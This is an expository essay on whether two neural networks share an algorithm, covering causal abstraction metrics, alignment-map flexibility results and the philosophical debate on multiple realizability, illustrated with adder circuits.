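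Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which depends on how much a single sample reveals about which of two distributions it came from. With this distance, the two steps in the air conditioner example have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. They prove that for any chain of abstractions, the total error never exceeds the sum of the steps' errors. Since this distance obeys the triangle inequality, two networks that are each close to the same high-level model by this measure must be fairly close to each other.

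### Preparing for a shift in advance

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, allow for a change in distribution when they construct an abstraction. They choose the translation between two causal models that minimizes the largest average error over all distributions within a given radius of the observed one. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A radius of zero gives an ordinary abstraction for a single distribution, and as the radius grows, the requirement approaches one that covers every distribution.

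A small Wasserstein distance, unlike a limit on the density ratio, allows inputs that never occurred before, as long as they are close to ones that did. Felekis and colleagues prove a limit on the worst-case error that combines the error on the old data with terms that grow with the radius. But the proof covers linear translations between models in which random noise is added to each variable, so a small shift in the noise has a proportionate effect.

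Neural networks have no such guarantee. For example, the XNOR network with one extra unit, from the discussion of exact abstraction, is right on (1, 0, 0, 0) but wrong on (1.01, 0, 0, 0).

In one experiment, Felekis and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in different colors and added noise to all of the test data. Their method had an average error of 215 with the radius set by their theory and 48 with the best radius they tried. The best competing method had an error of 471, and their own method with a radius of zero had an error of 22,201. On data from battery manufacturing, the improvement over the zero-radius version was much smaller, from 320 to 268 at best, with standard deviations above 140. The zero-radius version did slightly better on clean data from simple simulated systems.

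### Certificates for a declared distribution

The two-network bound treats $e_1$ and $e_2$ as known, but in practice researchers estimate them from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides error bars for such scores, including IIA. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the method gives a range for the average score under those distributions.

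The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded quantities. It guarantees an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true average, with 95% confidence, after $\ln(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ tests, or about 18,400 when $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point. If two networks each show 2% plain errors on a sample of that size, their true error rates could be as high as 3%. The bound on their disagreement then rises from 4% to 6%, or from 20% to 30% with $r = 5$.

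This version assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. But people tend to watch the results and stop when they look good, so Asiaee also gives ranges that remain valid however often someone checks. The more efficient of these adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments.

How often two networks match can depend heavily on the declared distribution of interventions. Asiaee compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with compressed versions that keep only some of the 512 units in a hidden layer. Each test swapped retained units at random. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version, which kept 256 units, matched the original about 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, the same version matched it only 69% of the time, and Asiaee could not certify any version at 90%.

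The method also lets a researcher search for failures without distorting the score. The researcher draws some tests from suspected trouble spots, and Asiaee multiplies each result by a density ratio to correct for the search. If 30% of the tests come from trouble spots and the rest from the declared distribution, no ratio exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. But a swap with zero probability under the declared distribution has a ratio of zero, so a failure there does not affect the score. Asiaee also cautions that a certificate shows how precise an estimate is but does not establish that the abstraction captures the right causal structure.

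*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), an earlier paper by Asiaee, bounds how often a compressed network and the original give different answers, based on how close their scores are. Suppose that after a swap the original's top answer leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, and every score in the compressed network is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. The top answer's score can then be at most $\varepsilon$ lower and any other answer's at most $\varepsilon$ higher, so the top answer stays the same. The probability that the two models give different answers is therefore no more than the probability that the lead is $2\varepsilon$ or less, plus the probability that some score differs by more than $\varepsilon$. Both probabilities depend on which inputs and swaps the researcher draws.

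### Causal scrubbing

With IIA, the researcher decides which swaps to make. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives them from the hypothesis under test. In the hypothesis, the researcher specifies which parts of the network matter and which input feature each one represents. The method then makes as many replacements as it can that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. Working back from the output, it replaces each important activation with one from a random dataset input that has the same feature, and each unimportant activation with one from any random input.

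For example, if a unit only records whether the first number is above 3, its value on (8, 0, 4) can replace its value on (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is correct, these swaps should leave the network's average performance unchanged. In an IIA test, by contrast, many swaps are supposed to change the output.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that checks whether parentheses balance. On their scale, 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with randomly shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which parts of the network mattered and how two of them worked kept 88% of the performance, and a more detailed one kept 72%. In tests of a small language model's ability to continue repeated sequences, a simple hypothesis kept 35% and a refined one kept 86%. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that they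 had thought they knew how to interpret these numbers but were actually confused.

The result depends on the dataset, much as IIA does. The replacements come from the dataset and the score is an average over it, so replacements that improve the score on some inputs can hide replacements that worsen it on others. If no other input in the dataset has the required feature, the method cannot replace anything, so a hypothesis that every activation carries every detail of the input passes automatically.

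The method also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together. On a dataset containing only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hypothesis that the hidden unit represents $X_2$ preserves 100% of the performance of both copying networks described earlier, including the one that copies $X_1$.

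## How freedom in the alignment map can empty the claim

A flexible alignment map can raise an IIA score by itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme case of this problem. If nothing restricts the map, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it.

The earlier proof about exact abstraction showed that two networks that share an algorithm have matching outputs. This theorem shows the converse, that two networks that both give the right answers on the tested domain share every algorithm that gives those answers. Finding one such algorithm in both networks therefore adds nothing to the observation that their answers match.

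### How the theorem works

An alignment map in the theorem first recodes each layer's activations reversibly into an equally long list of new coordinates, then assigns some of those coordinates to each high-level variable. To swap a variable, the researcher recodes the activations from the base and the source, copies the variable's coordinates from the source into the base, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish its run. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as the recoding, but the theorem allows any reversible recoding, however irregular.

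Sutter and colleagues leave the inputs unchanged and treat the network's top-scoring answer as its output. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one by one. This is true of text and of digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialized transformers almost surely have this property if we ignore rounding, and they found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network.
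- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

A tiny network that computes AND on two bits illustrates how the proof works. One hidden unit is $h = x_1 + 2x_2$, which is 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A second hidden unit is always 0, and the output ignores it. The network outputs 1 if $h$ is above 2.5. The proposed algorithm has a variable $B$ that copies $x_1$, and it outputs 1 if $B$ and $x_2$ are both 1.

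Suppose the recoding turns the activations $(h, 0)$ into the new coordinates $(h, h)$, so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. We assign the first coordinate to $B$ and read $B$ as 1 when that coordinate is 1 or 3. Swapping $B$ from the source input (1, 0) into the base input (0, 1) gives the new coordinates (1, 2). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it maps back to. The algorithm outputs 1 after this swap, so we choose the activations (3, 1), on which the network also outputs 1.

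The algorithm outputs 1 on three of the twelve mixed combinations like this one and 0 on the other nine. We let the three stand for (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3), and the nine for (0, 1) up to (0, 9). With this assignment, every swap gives the right output.

The same network also fits a different algorithm for AND, in which $B$ is 1 when the two bits differ, and the output is 1 when at least one input is 1 and $B$ is 0. After the swap above, this algorithm outputs 0. We can make it fit without changing the network by letting (1, 2) stand for activations on which the network outputs 0 and reassigning the other combinations in the same way.

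The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Uncountably many patterns of activation lead to each answer, because a small enough change in the activations leaves the top answer the same. Countably many inputs produce only countably many mixed combinations, so there is always an unused pattern with the right answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting, since building the recoding requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and of what the rest of the network does with them.

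### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them by gradient descent. They compared maps with no recoding, maps with a linear recoding, and maps whose recoding was a reversible neural network.

One task was indirect object identification. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then stops just before saying whom Kristi gave something to, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The networks were open language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters.

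Only the two largest models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, randomly initialized models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The largest model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of its training, and the most complex map gave it a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after that point. (The search sometimes failed. In one of five further training runs of that model, the network learned the task but no map scored well, which Sutter and colleagues put down to poor tuning.)

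The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover an untrained network. The algorithm cannot be an exact abstraction of an untrained network either, because the network's ordinary answers are wrong. The score can still be perfect, because the map is unable to correct a wrong answer only in runs that are equivalent to ordinary runs, and very few of the scored runs are. In the rest, the mixture of base and source is usually a new combination, and the map can turn it into activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm gives.

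Training an alignment map on an untrained network thus produces something close to the artificial network described earlier, which had high IIA but gave no correct plain answers. The 410-million-parameter model fits the same algorithm almost perfectly before and after training, but the two versions give different plain answers even on familiar inputs.

Sutter and colleagues computed these scores on sentences they had not used to fit the maps, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they used different names for fitting and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. They ran this test on one layer of one model size, but unlike the original test, it distinguished the network that could do the task from the one that could not.

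They also trained a small network on the matching puzzle behind the XNOR circuit, using lists of random numbers in place of shapes and faces. With linear maps, the IIA for the circuit dropped sharply in the third layer, while with non-linear maps it was almost perfect in every layer. An untrained version of the network reached an IIA of more than 80%.

One algorithm copies the entire first input into a variable, and its interchange intervention accuracy stayed near 50% under every map. A non-linear map could fit more than 99% of the swaps in a training set of 1,000, but no more than 55% in a set of 1.28 million. Geiger and colleagues cite such difficulties as a sign of how contorted the theorem's maps are. Their interpretation is fair for this algorithm, but not for indirect object identification, where gradient descent found maps that worked on untrained networks.

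### Many explanations of one small network

A single network can have several explanations even without any recoding. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations and test them all against the usual criteria.

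They followed two common strategies. Some researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its units compute. Others start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that carries it out. Neither strategy narrowed the possibilities to one explanation.

| What could vary | What Méloux and colleagues found in the XOR network |
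|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits gave every answer correctly |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the two algorithms they tried had an IIA of 100% |
| The algorithm's location | 159 perfect placements, counting both algorithms |

That makes 45,543 interpreted circuits and 159 placements, most of them incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained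 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network might likewise accept several explanations, which works as long as they agree about the cases of interest. "The inputs differ" and "the inputs add up to 1" are both correct rules for XOR on 0s and 1s, but they give different answers on (2, 0). If a network fits both rules equally well, the fit gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

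In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for a similar problem in three pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

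Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Yavuz measured this by comparing the scores of the two answers, without checking what text the models would write. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

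The groups of neurons kept their effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but on other questions their typical effect was only 9% to 18% of what it would take to make the two answers tie, compared with 152% to 189% on the original question. Because these groups are not complete algorithms, the results bear more on where an explanation is located than on which algorithm is right.

### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

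Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before interpretability research. On an early account of computation, a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs its states with the program's states so that both go through matching sequences. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this account makes claims about computation trivial. A rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of distinct physical states. If we pair these in order with the steps in some run of a program, the rock counts as running that program.

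David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must match each component of the program's state to a part of the physical system, and that the parts must affect one another as the components do. The list of the rock's states fails this requirement because it contains no information about what would have happened if one part had been different.

Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem amounts to a stronger triviality argument. Its maps give each variable its own coordinates and get the effects of interventions right, which is the kind of thing Chalmers demanded. One could reply that those coordinates aren't really parts of the network, since in the AND example we invented them to get the right result. But then Chalmers's account needs a rule for what counts as a part. The new argument is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already give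 the right answers, while the old one didn't require the rock to give any.

### Linear maps

The most common restriction on alignment maps allows only linear recodings, such as rotations. One argument for it is that later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. In practice, linear maps are also better at distinguishing models that perform a task well from models that don't. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout.

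Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. The formulas "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)" and "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)" always agree, but they use different intermediate steps. They trained one network to follow each formula, using swaps as well as ordinary inputs. With linear maps, each network had a perfect IIA for its own formula. For the other formula, IIA was about 75% in the network trained on the first and about 65% in the network trained on the second. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores for both formulas in both networks.

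This is good evidence that linear maps can tell two algorithms apart when non-linear ones cannot. But the training had placed each variable in its own set of units, where a linear map could certainly find it. Networks that learn without such guidance may store variables differently. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A strictly linear search would miss that structure. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but a researcher who searches only with linear maps is unlikely to find one.

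The restriction to linear maps may also be too loose. Their IIA sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that linear maps can also learn part of the task.

### The dispute over subspace interventions

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swaps along a linear direction can create what they called interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Both sides used the same toy network, which has three hidden units. On input $x$, the first and third units equal $x$ and the second is 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$.

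The third unit carries the input to the output. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is never active. But suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By this test, the direction seems to hold the input. The swap worked by using the difference in the first unit to activate the normally inactive second unit.

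Makelov and colleagues proposed a test for such cases. They split the direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that the next layer's weights map to zero. If swapping only the first part has a much smaller effect than swapping along the whole direction, the direction is illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues regarded as the correct answer. Swapping the whole unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping just its first part changes it only to 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies the unit as illusory.

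Wu and colleagues conclude that such effects are ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's activations and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They also doubt the evidence from a real model. When Makelov and colleagues tested indirect object identification in GPT-2, the directions they found in the intermediate layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of cases right. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, based on how far a swap shifts the scores of the two names.

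The reply shows that the proposed test is unreliable, but the original worry remains when the goal is prediction. In the toy network, swapping along the mixed direction controls the output well but is a poor guide to how the network gets its ordinary answers, because the second unit plays no role in them.

### Simplicity

Researchers could instead allow any map but prefer simpler ones. The experiments give this approach some support. As training of the largest Pythia model progressed, simpler non-linear maps became enough for a perfect score, so researchers can learn something from the complexity of the simplest successful map that they cannot learn from the score alone.

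Researchers have no agreed way to weigh an alignment map's simplicity against its accuracy. They faced the same question when they trained classifiers to read information from activations, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it. Méloux and colleagues could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

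### A permissive definition with stricter explanations

Geiger and colleagues suggest keeping the definition of implementation permissive, so that a network implements an algorithm if some reversible recoding makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. They reason that even a strange map would in principle let someone completely control the network in the algorithm's terms. They place stricter requirements on explanations, particularly those meant to predict behavior.

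They illustrate the difference with a variant of the XNOR circuit. It computes the final answer $D_2$ in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. A separate variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else depends on it. A new variable that is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal records whether the second pair matches. The one-step circuit becomes the original two-step circuit when it is written in terms of $D_1$ and this new variable.

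The interventions become awkward, though, because setting "the first pair matches" to 1 means setting $D_1$ to 1 and giving $D_2$ a new mechanism that depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that the one-step circuit follows the two-step procedure. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about whether the description is a good explanation, and that the circuit does implement the procedure in the minimal sense.

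Geiger and colleagues think the minimal sense is rarely enough, because researchers want to predict what a network will do on new inputs, and often after further training, and because most tasks have no precise boundary. An explanation that covers further training has to fit how the network learns. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of systems and tasks, so they don't propose a general rule.

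This division is useful for comparing two networks because it lets us say that both implement the same algorithm without implying that they will behave alike on new inputs. But it leaves open the hard question of which maps are fit for prediction, and calling a map natural because it predicted well would be circular.

### What two networks have to share

If the alignment maps are unrestricted and the theorem's assumptions hold, a shared abstraction means only that the two networks give matching answers on the tested domain. For it to be evidence of anything more, researchers have to choose a class of permitted maps before they see the scores, and make it narrow enough that some networks with the right answers fail. They can test whether it is narrow enough by trying the same maps on an untrained network and on a rival algorithm. If those score just as well, the maps are too flexible. Both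 networks then have to pass using maps from the same class and the same input and output maps, and both need good ordinary accuracy.

Narrow maps are still not enough. The two small networks that copied different inputs shared an exact abstraction without any recoding, but they differed on an untested input. Researchers also have to freeze each network's map after fitting it and test it on inputs that differ from the fitting set in some relevant way, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names.

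Comparing the two networks' answers on the new inputs would be simpler, but testing the maps as well can provide evidence about untested inputs. If a map fitted to some names also works on others, it probably captures something the network computes for names in general, which is a reason to expect it to work on more of them. That success is much weaker evidence about a new kind of sentence, where the network might use a different mechanism.

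## Multiple realizability: one algorithm, different mechanisms

A high-level kind, such as pain, memory or addition, is multiply realizable if different underlying mechanisms, called its realizers, can produce it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether facts learned from one realizer are a reason to expect the same of another. Much of that debate applies directly to two networks that share an abstraction.

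### Pain, money and laws with exceptions

Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind in 1967, as an objection to the theory that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state. If the theory were true of pain, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of the same physical-chemical state, and nothing incapable of pain could be in it. Putnam thought that almost certainly no such state exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that defenders of the theory also took it to hold by natural law, so any robot or Martian in pain would have to be in that state too.

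Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. His main example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but it may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a check. A physical description that covered all such exchanges would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Economists can still make true generalizations about money, even if the items on the list have nothing physical in common.

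Fodor also used multiple realizability to explain why laws outside physics have exceptions. Suppose psychologists have a law that A causes B, and A has three realizers. By the laws of physics, two of them lead to some realizer of B and the third does not. The psychological law then fails whenever the third realizer occurs, although every physical law holds. Psychologists could remove the exception by treating each realizer as a separate kind, but if they did this everywhere they would have no general laws left. Fodor preferred to keep the broad kinds and accept the exceptions.

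The exceptions come from differences between realizers, which the high-level law leaves out, so someone who knows only the law can't predict where it will fail.

### Kim's argument from jade

Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that mental kinds have many realizers and concluded that this was a more serious problem for psychology than Fodor thought. His argument is about whether such kinds are projectible, meaning that observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones. Someone can verify that all the coins in a pocket are copper by looking at each one, but this doesn't confirm a law about the next coin. Similarly, verifying an abstraction by running every input in the tested domain does little to support predictions about inputs outside it.

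The name "jade" covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Kim imagines that people have examined millions of pieces of jade, all green, and then discover from the records that every piece was jadeite. They have strong evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is. "Jade is green" seemed to be one well-confirmed law, but it combines these two claims.

Now suppose that psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Should they expect the same of Martians, whose pain has a completely different mechanism? Kim thinks not, for reasons that can be set out in steps:

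1. By the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it has one of pain's realizers, whether human, reptilian or Martian.
2. Regularities about pain hold because of how its realizers work. Pain makes people anxious because of the way human brains are wired.
3. The realizers have little in common.
4. Observed cases support a prediction about a new case only if the new case resembles them in the ways that matter.
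5. Observations of human pain therefore give no reason to expect the same of Martian pain, and pain in general is not projectible.

Since laws have to be projectible, Kim concludes that there can be no science of pain in general, only separate sciences of human pain, reptilian pain and so on. He later went further, arguing in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences* (2012) that only fundamental physics has laws, though the other sciences are still sciences. A forecaster can ignore this dispute, because the steps above concern prediction, whether or not the other sciences have laws.

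A medical example in Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) shows why the fourth step is hard to give up. In the example, ibuprofen has helped all 50,000 arthritis patients on record, each of whom also counts as having "arthritis or lupus". If the records confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, about whom they contain no information.

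But any kind can be split up with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, and green African emeralds are still good evidence about emeralds from elsewhere. Kim answers that emeralds are alike wherever they come from, while jadeite and nephrite differ. So the argument depends on the third step, and people have to find out case by case how much two realizers have in common.

### Fodor's and Block's replies

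According to Block, Fodor answered Kim in 1997 by distinguishing closed lists of realizers from open ones. The list for jade is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade. Even glass altered to look and behave like jade would not qualify. The list for pain is open because silicon creatures could feel pain, even if none exist. Fodor thought Kim had overlooked this difference. Block replies that it strengthens Kim's argument, and he seems to be right, since a list with unknown members gives even less basis for inference.

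Fodor's better point was that predictions across very different realizers often succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit without knowing anything about the pedestrian's neurons, while a record of the muscle movements so far would not be enough to predict it. Fodor admitted that he found it mysterious how such stable patterns arise from so much microscopic variety. Barry Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009) takes its title from Fodor's question about this mystery.

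Block offers part of an answer. He begins with what he calls the Disney Principle, that the laws of nature limit what can think and talk, even though teacups do both in Disney films. There may be many ways to build a simple logic gate but very few ways to build something that thinks. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push different systems toward the same features. For example, eyes that evolved separately work in somewhat similar ways because each has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information the light carries.

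These pressures make realizers alike only in some respects. Block separates features that selection, learning or design produced, within the limits set by nature, from side effects of one particular mechanism. His best example of the first group comes from Roger Shepard, who found that the probability of an animal or person treating a new thing like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. This holds for colors in pigeons and for Morse code in people. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this curve into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block would expect to find it in the next evolved creature anyone examines, and even in a general-purpose artificial one.

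For the second group, he describes pilots who flew unpressurized planes in the Second World War. When their sinuses expanded at altitude, some felt pain that turned out to come from old dental work done without a local anesthetic. Evolution is very unlikely to have selected for this, because our ancestors never encountered the conditions that cause it, so there is little reason to expect it in a creature whose pain works differently.

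Block concludes that kinds are "relative and graded". Pain may be projectible for one property and hardly at all for another, so the question of whether it is projectible has no answer until a property is specified. He admits that it is often hard to tell which features selection favored and which are by-products, and that nobody knows how tight the natural limits are. Even so, Block's question is better for a forecaster than Kim's, because it is about the property someone wants to predict rather than the whole kind.

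Other philosophers doubt that there are many clear cases of one function with different mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes a dilemma from Lawrence Shapiro. If two devices work in the same way, like a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one, they are not different realizations in any sense that matters. If they work in different ways, few interesting laws will be true of both. For example, camera eyes and compound eyes both let an animal see, but that generalization is too trivial to be an interesting law.

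An experiment on ferrets illustrates the difficulty. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see. But the skeptics cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science say that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the rewired cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. "Can see" is true of both groups only because it is loose enough to cover both normal and much poorer vision.

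### Two 8-bit adders

The disagreement is easier to judge with devices we understand completely. An 8-bit adder takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns a number in the same range. When the sum is above 255, an adder that wraps around subtracts 256 from it, while one that saturates returns 255.

Both types of adder give the correct sum whenever it is 255 or less, so the one-step model "return the sum" abstracts both exactly on 32,896 of the 65,536 possible pairs. They disagree on all the other 32,640 pairs, because the wrapping adder turns even the largest possible sum, 510, into 254.

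| Adder | 30 + 40 | 200 + 100 | 255 + 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping chip | 70 | 44 | 254 |
| Wrapping gears | 70 | 44 | 254 |
| Saturating chip | 70 | 255 | 255 |

The two chips can be almost identical inside. Each adds the numbers one binary place at a time and carries a 1 to the next place, as people do with decimal digits. In binary, 300 is 100101100, which has nine bits. The wrapping chip drops the leading 1 and returns 00101100, which is 44. The saturating chip computes the same eight bits but passes them through eight OR gates, which turn every bit into a 1 if there is a carry out of the top place. It therefore returns 11111111, which is 255. Sums up to 255 produce no such carry, so the extra gates don't change them.

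Someone who knows that a device is one of these two types of 8-bit adder only needs to learn what it does with the last carry to predict its output for 200 + 100. It doesn't matter whether the adder is made of transistors or of gear wheels that roll over from 255 to 0. The gears match the wrapping chip's output on every pair of inputs, though the two have almost nothing physical in common. The saturating chip differs from the wrapping chip by eight gates and matches its output on only half of the pairs. Kim is right that prediction requires similarity, but the similarity has to be in the part of the mechanism that the new input activates.

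If "adder" means a device that gets every sum up to 255 right, its answers to those sums follow from the definition. Whether the term is projectible matters only when someone has tested a sample of the sums and wants to predict the rest. A device that is wrong on 1% of the input pairs would pass 1,000 random tests only about 0.004% of the time, so passing them is strong evidence that it adds nearly all the untested pairs correctly. There is also reason to expect other adders to do well, because everyone who designs adders wants these sums to be right.

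For sums above 255, "adder" is projectible for the fact that the device will fail, but not for how it will fail. An observer who had seen only wrapping adders might conclude that adders return 44 for 200 + 100, and would be making the same mistake as the people who had seen only jadeite. But no 8-bit adder can return 300, so the observer can safely predict that the next one will get this sum wrong. This is a simple case of Block's Disney Principle.

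Knowing what an adder is for can help predict how it handles overflow. If 0 is black and 255 is white, a wrapping adder that brightens a pixel from 200 by 100 makes it nearly black, so an engineer building a chip for editing pictures is likely to choose saturation.

A forecaster can also find the difference between the chips without entering any sum above 255. Adding 127 and 128 gives 255 with no carries, and adding 1 and 1 produces a carry out of the lowest place. An interchange intervention can copy that carry into the run on 127 and 128. This adds 2, raising the total to 257, and a 1 carries through all the remaining places and out at the top. The wrapping chip returns 1 and the saturating chip returns 255.

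Both inputs are in the tested domain. The one-step model has no variable for the carries, so it abstracts both chips without making a prediction about the swap. A more detailed high-level model with a variable for each carry could not abstract both, because it would have to return both 1 and 255 after the same intervention. How much a shared abstraction supports a forecast therefore depends partly on how much of the mechanism it includes.

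### What carries over to neural networks

Kim's second argument, about causes, applies fully to networks. He holds that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer, because otherwise new powers would appear at the higher level from nowhere. This is hard to dispute for a network, because its output on any input follows from its architecture and weights. Matching an algorithm to the network does not change what it computes. If two networks process a new kind of input differently, sharing an algorithm on the tested domain will not make their outputs agree.

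Whatever the origins of two networks, results from one support a prediction about the other only if the networks are alike in ways that matter for the new input. A shared abstraction is some evidence of this because, as Block observes, any real resemblance makes further resemblance a bit more likely. But if the alignment map is unrestricted, two networks may share an abstraction without any real resemblance beyond giving the same answers.

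One step in Kim's argument, that the realizers have little in common, does not automatically apply to neural networks. Kim's Martians have no history in common with humans, whereas two networks often have the same training data, architecture and training method, and may differ only in their random starting weights. Kim thinks that neuroscientists can generalize from some people to others because human brains are similar enough, though he remarks that people are probably less alike than cars of the same Chevrolet model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that researchers learn about human vision by studying macaques, which would make little sense if the two species' brains worked in unrelated ways. Kim's argument therefore does not rule out predicting from one network to another when they have a common origin, but only experiments can show how similar a given pair is.

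Block's distinction seems to apply to trained networks because training, somewhat like selection, favors weights that give good answers on the training inputs. Successfully trained networks should therefore do similarly well on those inputs, and on others from the same source, even if their mechanisms differ. Off-distribution behavior is more like the pilots' tooth pain, a side effect that appears in conditions that played no part in shaping the mechanism.

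But seeing such a side effect in one system can still be evidence that a closely related system has it too. A doctor who has seen this pain in one pilot has good reason to expect it in another with similar dental work, because human nervous systems have a common origin. Two networks trained in the same way might likewise share accidental quirks on inputs far from their training data.

This makes agreement between related networks harder to interpret. If they give the same answers on new inputs, the cause may be their common origin rather than the algorithm they share. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare equally related pairs of networks, some that fit the same algorithm and some that do not. If the networks in both kinds of pairs agreed equally often on new inputs, knowing that two networks fit the same algorithm would not improve predictions of whether they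 will agree.

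## How to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm

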